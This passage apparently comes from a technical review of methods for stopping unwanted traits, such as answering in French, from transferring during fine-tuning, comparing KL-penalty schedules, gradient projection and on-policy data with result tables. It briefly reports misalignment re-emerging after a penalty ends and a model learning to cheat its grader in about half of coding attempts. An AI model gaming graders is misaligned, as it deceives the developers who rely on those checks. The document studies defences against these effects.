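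The mathematics result is also easier to achieve than it looks. Each teacher was a copy of the student with a different system prompt, so the student could already have written the same solutions some of the time. A KL penalty does little to hinder learning from such answers. It could hinder learning much more when the skill is new, as it did with the redefined arithmetic operators in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments.

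Early stopping failed to prevent the transfer, even though it usually ended training after about one epoch. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some layers were also less reliable than liminal training.

With a constant KL penalty, the mathematics score and the animal preference both rose gradually as the penalty weakened from a high value, but the mathematics score recovered first. A moderate penalty therefore kept most of the skill and blocked much of the preference. Liminal training, which applies the full penalty in the first epoch and none afterwards, did better than any constant penalty.

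### French as a side effect and as a target

The most revealing test used a visible style, the French that the student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, picked up from another model's mathematics solutions. The researchers asked the student model questions in English and counted how many answers a language detector classed as French. The next table compares schedules for the penalty, each with a maximum strength of 1. The last column gives the share of the mathematics gain from plain fine-tuning that the student kept.

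| Training | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.5% | 29.3% | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.6% | 59.1% | 100% |
| Full penalty in the first epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% | 91% |
| Steady fall throughout | 5.5% | 53.0% | 80% |
| Liminal schedule | 5.5% | 51.8% | 76% |
| Steady rise throughout | 4.3% | 41.2% | 40% |
| Full penalty in the last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% | 43% |
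| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% | 30% |

Early penalties gave the best combination of improving the student's mathematics and keeping it from answering in French. The constant and rising penalties also prevented answers in French, but they removed more than half of the gain in mathematics. Only the penalty confined to the last epoch did badly on both measures.

The figures for French are averages over all of training, which puts the late penalty at a disadvantage. Its 39.1% includes the two epochs before the penalty began, so it doesn't show how much French remained at the end. The mathematics scores are for the trained student and support the early schedules, but the experiment covers only one small student and one style.

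If the developer had wanted a French-speaking assistant, the results in the same table would count as a failure, because liminal training would have removed the whole trait and kept three quarters of a skill that the developer may not have cared about. Given a question in English, the base model assigns a fairly high probability to correct reasoning and a very low one to French, so the penalty discourages French whether or not the developer wants it. It would probably discourage sarcasm for the same reason.

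A developer training for a style could instead use a system prompt to make the base model write in that style, as suggested earlier for loss filtering. The penalty would then pull the student toward readable French or sarcasm, while still discouraging garbled text. This use of a prompted base model also needs testing.

### Does the effect last?

By the end of liminal training, the penalty is zero, so the loss has the same minimum as in plain fine-tuning. With enough further training, the student should therefore learn whatever it would have learned without the penalty. Any lasting benefit has to come from the path training takes. For example, the student might settle early on a solution in which the unwanted behaviour no longer reduces the loss much.

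*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found no such benefit in a small image network. The experiment resembled Feng and colleagues' experiment, in which a student learns to recognise digits by matching a teacher's other outputs on images of noise. Here the teacher had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and the student reached 55.3% accuracy on MNIST digits, where chance is about 10%.

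Liminal training lowered this to 49.0%, so 86% of the above-chance transfer remained. The penalty slowed the transfer during the first epoch, but the transfer sped up again as the penalty faded. The result is an average over 100 runs, so it is unlikely to be due to random variation.

The cause was a small but persistent overlap between two gradients. One was the gradient for matching the extra outputs, and the other was the gradient for recognising digits. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, but it was positive in 78% of the training steps. To test whether this overlap mattered, Kitkana and Arora removed it. If g is the gradient the student trains on and t is the gradient for the unwanted skill, they replaced g, whenever the two had a positive dot product, with

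g − (g·t/|t|²) t

This is the part of g orthogonal to t. Accuracy on the digits fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before.

Removing the overlap requires computing t, and Kitkana and Arora used 10,000 labelled digits for that. A developer could do something similar, but only for a side effect someone has thought to measure. To keep the sarcasm and stop the insults, for example, the developer could collect a few hundred insulting and polite answers and remove the part of each step that makes the insults more likely. The answers must all be equally sarcastic, or the correction would remove sarcasm too.

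The results disagree about what happens when a penalty ends. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, misalignment became general again, and in the MNIST network, the digit skill transferred once the penalty was gone. But French stayed at 7.3% on average when the penalty applied only to the first of three epochs. The MNIST result doesn't refute the French one, because the MNIST network differs from a language model in many ways, including its random starting weights and unusual task. Yanagisawa and colleagues don't identify the mechanism behind their results, and they trained for only three epochs. A developer who uses a fading penalty should check the side effect at several checkpoints after the penalty reaches zero.

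### Training on the student's own answers

The student may also need a weaker KL penalty if its training data is closer to what it would write itself. On-policy data is data that the model in training has just generated. Reinforcement learning uses it at every step, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually uses a fixed set of answers from another source.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-3B separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier ability, even without a KL penalty. The KL divergence between the base model and the student, measured on the new task, predicted how much the student had forgotten. In a small image task, KL(base‖student) explained 96% of the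 variation in forgetting, while no measure of the change in weights explained more than 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

A simple case shows why on-policy training stays close to the base model. If a developer samples answers from a model and keeps only those that pass a test, the kept answers follow the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the model among all distributions that always pass. If the base model is sarcastic 5% of the time, keeping only its sarcastic answers gives KL(data‖base) = log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. A steered teacher might instead write answers of which 80% are sarcastic in the same way as the base model's and 20% are garbled. If the base model would garble one answer in a million, the divergence is 4.7 nats, even though less of the data is sarcastic. About half of that divergence comes from the garbled answers.

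Forgetting seems to depend more on the source of the data than on the training algorithm. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the base model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting in most of its experiments. But supervised training on correct answers from the initial model still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, even though no correct answers could be closer to the base model at the start of training. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially. The learning rate may also matter, because lowering it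 in supervised training reduced forgetting but also reduced the gain on the new task.

Both papers measure the loss of earlier abilities, which is a different problem from garbling or an unwanted habit. On-policy data doesn't prevent a side effect that the training rewards. In Zhao and colleagues' coding experiment, the model trained only on its own attempts, but without a KL penalty it learned to cheat the grader in about half of them.

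For the sarcastic assistant, the developer could have the student write several answers to each question, keep those that a judge rates both sarcastic and readable, train on them, and repeat this in each epoch. If the student is rarely sarcastic unprompted, the developer could generate the first round of answers with a system prompt asking for sarcasm. Stray tokens would enter the data only if the student wrote them and the judge missed them. Insults would still enter the data unless the judge also scored politeness, and the student could learn them as readily as the sarcasm.
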